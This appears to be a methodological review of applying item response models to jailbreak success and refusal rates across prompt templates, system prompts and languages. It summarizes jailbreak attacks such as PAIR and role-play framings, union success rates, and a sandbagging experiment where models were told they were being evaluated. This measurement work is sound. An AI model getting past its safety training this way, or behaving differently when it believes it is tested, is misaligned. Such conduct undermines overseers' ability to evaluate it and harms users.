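Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used such results to predict how often jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, succeed on a given model. Their data were the replies of 79 models to 2,622 probes. In each of 200 random splits, they trained on 50 models and treated the other 29 as new, giving the method the new models' replies to between 1 and 100 probes. A keyword rule counted a reply as a successful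 attack if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases and was at least 10 characters long. They also checked a subsample with a language model as judge.

They compared three sources of information. The simplest is the new model's own success rate on the probes it was given. The second is a Rasch model whose probe difficulties come from the training models. The third, which they call behavioral geometry, uses a text encoder to turn every reply into a vector. The distance between two models is the average difference between their vectors on the same probes, and each model gets a position in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible. The method then predicts the new model's success rate from the training models' known rates and positions.

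With five probes, a weighted combination of all three had an average error of 10.8 points under the keyword rule, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. The Rasch model did better than geometry alone from ten probes onward, which suggests that probes that work on some models tend to work on others. Compared with plain sampling, combining geometry with the sample rate lowered the average error by 5.2 points at five probes, 2.4 at ten and 0.3 at fifty. Borrowing from other models can thus substitute for the first few dozen answers but adds little after that.

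Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 system prompts on a single model, Gemma 3 4B, so the results form a template grid for a safety outcome. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the system prompt. They tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of the system prompts and scored the result by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.25 for guessing. The combination of geometry and sample rate scored 0.73 with 10 probes per system prompt and 0.86 with 50. Across different models, the corresponding scores were 0.84 and 0.94. Unlike PromptEval, the method needs the full results for some system prompts before it can predict the others.

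### Do template effects carry over between models?

Sharing template effects would save the most cells, but the evidence that they can be shared is weak. In the MMLU template rankings of Maia Polo and colleagues, Kendall's W across models was at most about 0.25 in any subject. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is $\bar r = (mW-1)/(m-1)$ for $m$ rankings, so with 15 models, a W of 0.25 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.07.

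Averaging the rankings of many models helps somewhat. If the rankings of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.2, the average ranking of 14 models has a correlation of about 0.39 with the ranking of the fifteenth. That explains about 15% of the variation in how the new model ranks the templates, even in the subject with the most agreement. Some of the disagreement is noise, however, so the models' underlying rankings may agree more than the measured ones. An average subject has about 250 questions, so one extra correct answer moves a template's score by 0.4 points, and many templates are only a point or two apart.

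Borrowing from other tasks run on the same model isn't much better on average. For the median model, W across the 57 subjects was 0.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between two subjects. For Gemma-7B-it the correlation was 0.44, so results on some subjects would help considerably in predicting which templates do well on the others. The best templates for Gemma-7B-it and for Mistral-7B-v0.1, the model with the next most consistent ranking, were both full of commas, so even models from different developers can do best with similar templates.

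Helm and colleagues directly tested whether template effects transfer between models, using a jailbreak defense that puts an example of an attack and a refusal before every prompt. The example is therefore part of the template. They picked the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 models and then used it on other models. When a keyword rule judged the responses, an example chosen for a randomly selected model worked no better than an example chosen at random. An example chosen for the model with the most similar behavior lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 points for one chosen for another model from the same provider. When a language model judged the responses, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any example at all, and similarity between models added a little.

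Template effects carry over better when the same model reads the templates. When Helm and colleagues chose examples for 21 of the Gemma system prompts, 10 of the prompts had the same best example. Some judge prompts in the AlpacaEval experiment raised all four models' scores, possibly because a single judge read every prompt. An evaluator with complete grids for one configuration of a model therefore has better reason to borrow its template effects for another configuration of that model than for a model from a different family.

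## Do refusals follow an item response model?

Several groups fitted item response models to safety benchmarks in 2026 and reported good fits. Their respondents are different language models, and their items are requests that every language model receives in the same format. Maia Polo and colleagues use the same formulas but put the templates of a single language model in the examinees' place. They assume that these templates differ from each other in the orderly way that examinees do. A good fit across language models does not show that this assumption holds.

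When the respondents are language models, the Rasch log-odds are $\theta_m - b_j$ for language model $m$ and request $j$. For a single language model, $\theta_m is constant, so $\sigma(\theta_m - b_j)$ is just another way to write the request's own probability of a 1, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out. The formula has no term for the template. Adding one requires a further assumption, for instance that template $i$ changes $\theta_m$ to $\theta_m + t_i$ and leaves the difficulties $b_j$ unchanged.

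Language models also differ from each other much more than templates usually do, which makes an orderly pattern easier to find. Suppose every respondent departs from the Rasch pattern by a random amount on each request, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. If the language models' $\theta$ values have a standard deviation of 2, these departures account for only 6% of the variance between respondents on a given request. In the earlier refusal example, 100 templates have true refusal rates around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, or about 0.33 log-odds, so the same departures would account for 69% of the variance.

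### Discrimination and information

Most of the safety studies use the 2PL model:

$$P(Y_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big).$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the value of $\theta$ at which the respondent has a 50% chance of a 1. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how fast that chance changes around this point. When $\theta$ goes from one unit below $b_j$ to one unit above it, the probability rises from 38% to 62% if $a_j = 0.5$, and from 12% to 88% if $a_j = 2$. A request with high discrimination clearly separates strict language models from lax ones. The Rasch model gives every request the same discrimination.

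Discrimination also determines how much an answer reveals about the respondent. The usual measure is the Fisher information,

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big),$$

and the standard error of $\theta$ after a set of answers is roughly one divided by the square root of their total information. An item is most informative when the respondent has an even chance on it. At that point one answer to an item with $a_j = 2$ is worth sixteen answers to an item with $a_j = 0.5$.

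### Do all requests separate strict from lax equally well?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, once per model-item pair at temperature zero. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and they class Health-ORSC as a test of contextual harm. They scored a response 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, generally a refusal on the harmful requests and an answer on OR-Bench-Hard.

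Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks with likelihood-ratio tests, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. The evidence per item is weaker than those results suggest. Their figures imply that twice the log-likelihood rose by 2.6 to 5.7 per item when each item had its own discrimination, compared with about 1 expected by chance alone. The Akaike information criterion, with a penalty of 2 per extra parameter, selects the 2PL on every benchmark. The Bayesian information criterion, with a penalty of about 5.1 here, selects equal discriminations on seven of the eight. They chose the 2PL because equal discriminations contradict the wide spread in the fitted values.

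Estimates of discrimination are also unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the language models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated their discrimination in the other. These items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With a prior that pulls extreme values back, they kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

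All of this took about 170 answers per item. An evaluator who samples 800 cells for 100 requests has only eight per item and has to assume equal discriminations, as the Rasch model does, although the data from language models suggest that they are unequal. If they are also unequal when the template varies instead of the language model, a template that makes a language model slightly stricter will change the outcome mainly on a few sensitive requests, and the Rasch model will spread the change over too many requests.

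### One kind of strictness or several?

To see whether the benchmarks measure the same thing, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each and obtained eight values of $\theta$ for each of 134 language models. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations among the eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors for the benchmarks that make them up:

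- Refusal strictness combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end with OR-Bench-Hard at the other.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Among multidimensional models fitted directly to the items, the two-dimensional model had the best Bayesian criterion, but accuracy on held-out language models improved up to four dimensions, by less each time. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks that score replies by string matching, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. In *OR-Bench* (2024), AdvBench and another set of toxic prompts ranked language models almost identically,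 with a rank correlation of 0.991.

The factors matter less when all the requests come from one benchmark. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 language model configurations, which differ in the model or its sampling settings, on 315 harmful prompts from the MultiJail benchmark in ten languages. They compared the strength of the first factor with that of the second and required a ratio above 3 before treating the data as one-dimensional. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail. On XSafety, which covers 14 categories of harm, it was 3.31, which they call borderline. There is therefore little reason to expect a single $\theta$ per template to describe a template grid that mixes harmful requests with questions about truthfulness. It is more likely to describe a grid of harmful requests alone.

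Zhang, Patel and colleagues also showed that random sampling can easily hide a simple structure. In data they simulated with a single underlying factor, the first principal component explained only 24% of the variance with one reply per cell, 73% when they averaged ten replies, and more than 85% with thirty. If a language model's replies are this random, a template grid with one run per cell will look disorderly even when the Rasch model is exactly right.

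OR-Bench-Hard has this position because language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and refusing a harmless request counts as a failure. Its correlations with the two main harm benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, were between −0.67 and −0.77. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three benchmarks with their original scoring, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking on the average. After they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher value meant more refusal on all three benchmarks, the correlation was 0.96.

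Other data do not show this trade-off. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of harmful compliance. The small sample alone does not explain the difference, because the correlation's approximate 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.41. However, Al Hasan and Biswas count a reply to a toxic prompt as harmful only if its content is unsafe, so a model can be harmless without refusing, while the harm benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mostly reward refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas's sample also includes unusual models such as Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model that refused 40.70% of benign prompts on OR-Bench but still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones. Strictness may therefore describe refusals well and harmful output much less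 well.

### How many requests does a ranking need?

Once the item parameters are known, an evaluator can run only the informative items. Computerized adaptive testing starts with an average value of $\theta$, runs the item with the most Fisher information at that value, updates $\theta$ from the answer, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item parameters on three quarters of the language models and tested the method on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items the reduction was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

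Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six benchmarks, holding out ten language models at a time. They looked for the smallest number of items at which the adaptive ranking of those ten had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking on the full benchmark. The last two columns give the correlations at that number:

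| Benchmark | Items | Language models | Items needed | Adaptive | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | not reached at 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

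Adaptive testing used 80% to 99.9% fewer items than running the whole benchmark on the first four benchmarks. On the largest, AIR-Bench, random choice reduced the number of items nearly as much: 38 random items, 99.3% fewer than the full benchmark, reached a correlation of 0.93.

Random items did slightly better than adaptive ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 items. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 language models for SafetyBench and held out ten, so they estimated the parameters of more than 11,000 items from 19 answers each. Many of the items with the highest estimated discrimination probably got those estimates by chance, and adaptive testing selects exactly those items. The 2PL itself does not seem to be the problem, because $\theta$ estimated from random items ranked the models as well as a plain average did.

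Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the group of language models used to estimate them. To choose cells by information, an evaluator would need difficulties and discriminations in advance, but cannot assume that those from such a study apply to the templates of one language model.

### What happens near 100%

Many current language models score close to the maximum on safety tests. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies to more than 95% of the prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues report that the 2PL still separates these 67 models, with $\theta$ values from 1.19 to 6.06, and they see this as an advantage over the raw score.

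Much of the added separation comes from the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 100%. The gap between 95.7% and 99.9% is only 4.2 points but 3.8 units of log-odds. The stretching adds no data, so scores in this region depend on very few failures. A model that is safe on 99.9% of 1,000 prompts has failed on one, and a second failure would lower its log-odds by 0.7. The Fisher information is also low, since $P(1-P)$ is about 0.001 for an item on which the model is safe 99.9% of the time. Templates with very high refusal rates have the same problem because their scores depend on a few exceptional cells.

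### Two tests closer to the template case

Some of these studies change the prompt while keeping the language model the same. In an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberately behaving differently in a test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. These instructions raised $\theta$ by a median of 1.69 units across 196 HarmBench items. They then computed a person-fit statistic, which is lower when a pattern of answers is less probable for a respondent with that $\theta$. For example, it is low for a model that complies with the most blatant requests and refuses the subtle ones. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary language models.

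The statistic flagged 2 of 11 runs with a plainly worded system prompt and 2 of 10 with a persona. In these runs, the cautious prompt made a language model answer much as a stricter model would, as template estimation assumes. The statistic flagged 7 of 10 runs with a third wording, which gave the model an incentive. When the instruction applied to only one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, the statistic flagged at least 80% of runs under every wording, so it can detect uneven effects. However, each condition had only about ten runs, and a model that refuses nearly everything gives few surprising answers to detect. All the prompts were also meant to make the model more cautious, whereas most templates differ in format or phrasing.

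Translation is another change that applies to every request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues extended the 2PL with language effects. The log-odds of a safe reply from configuration $m$ to prompt $j$ in language $L$ are

$$a_j\big[(\theta_m + \delta_{mL}) - (b_j + \gamma_L + \tau_{jL})\big].$$

Here $\gamma_L$ makes every prompt in a language harder or easier by the same amount, $\delta_{mL}$ adjusts for how well that configuration handles the language, and $\tau_{jL}$ lets a prompt be unusually hard in one language. They fitted the model to 80% of the cells and predicted the rest. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.888 without $\tau$ and 0.940 with it.

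A common shift predicted most outcomes well, but adding the prompt-specific terms clearly improved the predictions. Some of these terms reflected mistranslations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Zhang, Patel and colleagues estimated $\tau$ from 1.9 million replies, with a prior that keeps most values close to zero. A few hundred cells would be too few to estimate 2,835 such terms. The language effects also depended on the language model, and 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English.

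### When more is not better

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to using ordinary IRT curves for propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. In an IRT model, a higher $\theta$ always raises the chance of success. That suits a capability, since knowing more mathematics doesn't make an exam harder, but having too much of a propensity can be as bad as having too little.

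Their example is a choice between a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The expected values are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best on average. A respondent who is too averse to risk takes the \$10, and one who is too fond of it takes the chance at \$500. Success is likely only when risk aversion lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$.

To represent the band, they multiply a logistic curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit:

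$$P(Y=1) = A\;\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

With $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$, half the width of the band, the other two quantities are

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}.$$

Without these corrections, the product is too low for narrow bands. With $a = 1$ and a band from 0 to 1, a respondent in the middle would have only a 39% chance of success. The factor $A$ raises the peak to 100%, and $a'$ makes the sides steeper as the band gets narrower, which keeps the probability at the limits close to 50%. For a band from −1 to 1 with $a = 1$, the corrected chance of success is 100% at $\theta = 0$, 57% at either limit, 7% at $\theta = \pm 2$ and 0.5% at $\theta = \pm 3$.

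The ordinary 2PL is a special case of the two-sided model. If nothing counts as too much, $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1, and the formula becomes the 2PL with difficulty $b_l$. If nothing counts as too little, $b_l$ goes to negative infinity, the first curve becomes 1, and only the falling curve remains.

In their experiments, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated only $\theta$ from the answers. GPT-4.1 set each item's limits by assigning it a band, using a rubric they wrote with levels from −3 to +3 for each propensity. They did not study refusal, but four other propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

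They tested each of 12 language models without a system prompt and with seven system prompts that asked for different levels of the propensity. The respondent is thus a language model combined with a system prompt, as in template estimation. For most models and propensities, the estimated $\theta$ followed the requested level closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, but there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for Nemotron on introversion. This shows that one number can track a strong, deliberate instruction, but not that the two-sided curve fits the individual answers better than an ordinary one would.

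Adding propensities to capability ratings somewhat improved predictions of whether a language model would answer correctly. On six existing benchmarks, the average area under the ROC curve rose by 0.019 when the predictor had not seen the benchmark, and by only 0.0015 when it had been trained on items from the same benchmarks.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method with rubrics for 28 propensities, including agreeableness, conformity and need for power, and 8,376 items written by GPT-4o. Each item is meant to separate two neighboring levels and comes with the range of levels at which a respondent should choose correctly. GPT-5.1 then rated the items without seeing these ranges. It gave exactly the same range for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. With $a = 1$, a difference of one level can change the predicted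 chance of success from 50% to 73%.

Every original range in the battery extends to one end of the scale, for example from −2 to +3 or from −3 to 0, so a simple rising or falling curve would describe each item. The two-sidedness appears only when rising and falling items are combined. Romero and colleagues checked only that the ranges were consistent and did not estimate the propensity of any AI system.

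### When does a refusal rate need a two-sided curve?

If refusal counts as 1 on every item, an ordinary item response curve is enough. A stricter template makes refusal more likely on both harmful and harmless requests, and harmless requests have higher difficulties. This agrees with the opposite positions of OR-Bench-Hard and the harm benchmarks on the strictness factor.

The score is no longer monotone in $\theta$ if 1 means the right response and the grid contains both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose half the requests are harmful, and the model refuses them with probability $\sigma(2(\theta+1))$, while the other half are harmless, and it answers them with probability $\sigma(2(1-\theta))$. With a template at $\theta = 0$, the model responds correctly 88% of the time. It refuses nearly everything at $\theta = 3$ and nearly nothing at $\theta = -3$, and both templates score 51%. The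 evaluator can avoid this without a two-sided curve by reversing the outcomes on the harmless half, so that 1 always means a refusal, or by reporting separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

A two-sided, hill-shaped curve is needed when the right response to a single request lies between refusing and complying fully. Al Hasan and Biswas sort replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. For a question about explosives, safe compliance might mean explaining the chemistry in general terms without giving a recipe. As strictness rises, unsafe compliance becomes rarer and refusal more common, while safe compliance first increases and then decreases. An evaluator who scores only safe compliance as 1 would therefore need the hill-shaped curve. Al Hasan and Biswas avoid this problem for toxic prompts by counting both refusal and safe compliance as safe, which makes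 the outcome monotone in strictness.

Intermediate replies seem to be uncommon on clearly harmful requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had a judge grade replies from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe refusal) and found that most grades were at the extremes. They reduced the grades to two outcomes after finding that a model for ordered grades gave the same rankings. Ambiguous requests are harder to code. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts as benign or mostly harmless, and native speakers pointed out a seemingly benign one that asks how to keep criminals from using one's credit card information. Refusing such a prompt counts as safe on this benchmark, so a template can raise its score by making the language model less useful.

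## Does a template change every request's outcome in the same way?

Under the Rasch model, a template change shifts the log-odds of every request's outcome by the same amount. In this section, an outcome of 1 means that the language model complied with a harmful request, unless the text says otherwise. The log-odds of a 1 are $\theta_i - \beta_j$ for template $i$ and request $j$, so replacing template A with template B changes them by $\theta_B - \theta_A$. If a role-play framing raises the log-odds by 1.1, it triples the odds of compliance on every request. A 1% chance of compliance becomes 3%, 10% becomes 25%, and 50% becomes 75%.

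The percentage-point changes differ between requests, but this is consistent with a template shifting every request's log-odds by the same amount. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) covers requests for local service recommendations, worded in several ways. In one experimental condition, a wording that asked for a list never drew a refusal. Wordings about advice or trust drew refusals 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes, but never for restaurants. A single shift can produce this pattern. Suppose that, under the list wording, the log-odds of refusal are −5 for doctors and −12 for restaurants. A shift of 6 raises the refusal rate from 0.7% to 73% for doctors and from practically zero to 0.2% for restaurants, which would still appear as zero in an ordinary sample.

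The Rasch model cannot represent a crossing. If request $j$ is more likely than request $k$ to get compliance under one template, it must be more likely under all of them. Some framings could break this rule. A fictional frame could make a language model more willing to write a threatening speech, which a character might plausibly give, without making it more willing to reveal someone's home address. An anxious tone could affect responses to medical questions but not to questions about weapons. A translation can change the meaning of individual requests.

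### Two templates that work on opposite requests

The smallest failure needs two templates and two types of request, with equally many requests of each type:

| | Type 1 requests | Type 2 requests | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance under template A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Compliance under template B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rasch prediction for either template | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both templates have the same total, so the fit gives them the same $\theta$. Every request gets compliance exactly once, so all the $\beta_j$ are equal too. The prediction is 50% in every cell, and both template scores are right. The predicted union rate is

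$$\hat U = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[1-\prod_{i=1}^{I}(1-\hat p_{ij})\Big] = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%,$$

while the true union rate is 100%. More data would not help, because this example already uses the complete grid. The gap can also be larger. With ten types of request and ten templates that each work on one type, the fit predicts 10% everywhere and a union rate of 65%, and the truth is again 100%.

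The template scores are right only for this mix of requests. If 90% of a product's user requests are of type 1, the true compliance rates are 90% for A and 10% for B, but the fit still predicts 50% for both.

A predicted union rate can also be far too high, for a different reason. Suppose all 100 templates get compliance on the same 20 of 1,000 requests. With 800 cells, the fit has at most one outcome per request, so it can't identify those 20 requests, and a strong penalty makes it predict about 2% for every cell. The predicted union rate is then 87%, while the true rate is 2%.

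### Union rates in attack studies

The best evidence on overlap between templates comes from research on jailbreaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers on attacks should publish the union rate over all tested configurations as well as the best single rate. They used PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds, and ran it with three templates on 100 requests from HarmBench. The templates instruct the attacking model, so each request still gets its own wording. The last column below is the union rate that would result if success under one template told nothing about success under another:

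| Target and round | Success rates of the three templates | Measured union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, round 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, round 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, round 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, round 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, round 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, round 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 93% | 96% |

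After three rounds, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests for Mistral-7B and 75% for Qwen3-0.6B, while the three templates together succeeded on 88% and 93%. An auditor who reports only the best template therefore understates a persistent attacker's success rate by 18 or 19 percentage points. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates complement each other.

These numbers do not show that additivity fails, however. If the templates specialized in different requests, as A and B do, the union would be higher than independence predicts, but all six measured unions are slightly lower. The Rasch model also predicts unions below the independence figure, because requests that are easy under one template are easy under the others, so the successes overlap. If request difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 log-odds, the model reproduces both third-round unions to within about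 a point. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only about 81% for Mistral-7B, leaving 7 points to explain some other way. The union rate can't settle whether additivity holds without an estimate of how much request difficulty varies.

A second attack in the same paper gives stronger evidence against a single scale of difficulty. Its 36 configurations combine six values of one setting with six values of another. On Llama-3.1-8B, only configurations with two particular values of one setting succeeded. The six configurations at the more effective value had success rates between 1% and 17% and together succeeded on 31 of the 100 requests, compared with about 49 if their successes had been independent. The six at the other value had rates of 4% to 8% and together succeeded on 16 requests instead of about 30. Within each group, the same requests kept succeeding. To fit this, a Rasch model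 needs request difficulties with a standard deviation of about 2 log-odds. If both groups shared the same difficulties, roughly 11 of the 16 requests should also be among the 31.

The union over all 36 configurations was 43 requests, so only 4 were in both groups. Most requests that were easy at one value were not easy at the other. The counts are small, and some successes may be garbled replies that the automated judge misread. Even so, a template effect common to all requests cannot produce this kind of crossing.

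A union rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize comparisons between one-shot success rates and "Top-1" rates, which count a request if any of several tries succeeds. They sampled replies to 100 malicious requests under different decoding settings. The average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests differed much more from one another as the temperature rose. These differences affect the union rate even when the one-shot rate is the same. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, ten tries give a union rate of 20%, but if every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, ten tries give 89%. Trying three templates also means trying three times, so part of the gap in the PAIR results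 may come from repetition rather than wording.

### Do framings affect some kinds of request more?

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in 11 hazard categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with 11 types of attack. The attacks raised the overall share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average, 35.7%.

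The attacks affected the categories very differently. On plain requests, the unsafe rate was 1.56% for violent crimes, or 3 replies out of 192, and 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, every category was between 14.78% and 22.66%. The attacks therefore multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by at least 10.9 for violent crimes and by at most 1.15 for sexual content. Random error in the three replies is not enough to explain this difference, because even if the true plain rate for violent crimes were 4.5%, the attacks would still have multiplied the odds by more than 3.6.

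Two other explanations are harder to exclude. First, a category average can hide a shift common to all its requests. If a fifth of the sexual-content requests almost always get an unsafe reply and the rest almost never do, a moderate shift in log-odds on every request leaves the average close to 20%. Second, Maple, Yucel and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. If the judges did this at a similar rate for all attacked requests, measured unsafe rates would rise most in the categories where they were lowest.

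If the effect is real, it has a simple form. The attacks reduced the differences between categories, as one would expect if the model reacted to the framing and paid less attention to the request. The reaction can also go toward refusal. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse because they recognize the form of the attack. A statistical model can describe this with one additional number per template, a slope $c_i$ that shrinks or stretches the differences between requests:

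$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - c_i\,\beta_j.$$

A template with $c_i = 0$ gives every request the same outcome probability. If $c_i = 1$ for every template, the statistical model is the Rasch model.

Some framings act like a general shift. Helm and colleagues tested a defense that puts an example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt. On 100 harmless prompts, it lowered the tested models' average compliance from 73% to 41% when a keyword rule judged the replies, and from 68% to 47% when a language model did. The success rate of attacks they had not used to choose the example fell by about the same number of points. The example made the models more reluctant in general and did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

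### How to separate a general shift from specific ones

Educational testers call a question biased in this sense when two groups of equal ability perform differently on it. For example, a word problem about baseball can be biased against students who have never seen the game. The technical term is differential item functioning. The translation model of Zhang, Patel and colleagues represents it as $\tau_{jL}$, the shift of request $j$ in language $L$ beyond the general shift $\gamma_L$.

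The data alone can't separate $\gamma_L$ from $\tau_{jL}$, because adding 1 to $\gamma_L$ and subtracting 1 from every $\tau_{jL}$ in that language leaves all predictions unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues fixed the zero point by holding $\tau$ close to zero for 40 anchor requests. To choose them, they discarded requests that were almost always or almost never safe, then kept the 40 whose fitted curves differed least between English and the other languages. For the other requests they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values toward zero but lets a few be large. With anchors chosen by a traditional method, the estimates of the two kinds of shift were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value. With their own anchors and the horseshoe prior, it was 0.08.

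In a simulation where half the requests had a request-specific shift, the procedure for picking anchors failed when all of these shifts went in the same direction. About 60% of the anchors it picked were shifted requests, compared with 50% for a random choice. When the shifts were split equally between the two directions, only 4% were. A template that loosens the model on half of the requests and leaves the others alone is therefore the hard case, because the data make it difficult to distinguish from a template that loosens the model a little on every request and tightens it on the other half.

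On the real data, the specific shift toward unsafe replies was larger than the general shift for 44% of the non-anchor requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, it was larger for 17% to 27% of them. The largest specific shifts were mostly in requests about theft, other property crime and weapons, while requests about discrimination had smaller ones. The estimates were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between two halves of the data.

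Mistranslations explain little of this, since measures of translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variance in $\tau$. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme shifts, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of those requests mentioned things specific to one country, such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the target language.

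General properties of requests and models still predict outcomes well. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues held out an entire language and predicted its outcomes from the other nine, the area under the ROC curve was 0.875, compared with 0.94 for random held-out cells. Predictions from the language's average rate alone were close to guessing, at 0.53. By analogy, an evaluator who knows how difficult each request is can predict quite well which requests will fail under a new template, and template-specific terms improve the predictions further.

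### Refusal grids that already exist

Nobody seems to have published a test of PromptEval or matrix completion on a template grid of refusals. The data for such a test exist, at least in part:

| Grid | Templates or equivalent | Requests | Language models | Cells per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (SORRY-Bench) | 20 rewritten styles and the original | 440 | 8 | 9,240 |
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues (MultiJail) | 10 languages | 315 | 61 configurations | 3,150, run ten times each |
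| Helm and colleagues | 100 system prompts | 2,622 | 1 | 262,200 |
| Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (second attack) | 36 attack configurations | 100 | 3 | 3,600 |

Helm and colleagues come closest to the intended use, since they estimate a system prompt's vulnerability from a few dozen answers. However, they compared their method with a Rasch model only across language models and did not fit a Rasch model to the system prompts. Their grid would suit a test of additivity well because it has 100 templates, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote to resemble real deployments. The replies were sampled at temperature 1, so a few apparent request-specific effects would be due to chance.

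The individual outcomes on MultiJail are public, but they include only ten rows for each model configuration, which is enough to study request-specific shifts but too few to study the tails of a template distribution.

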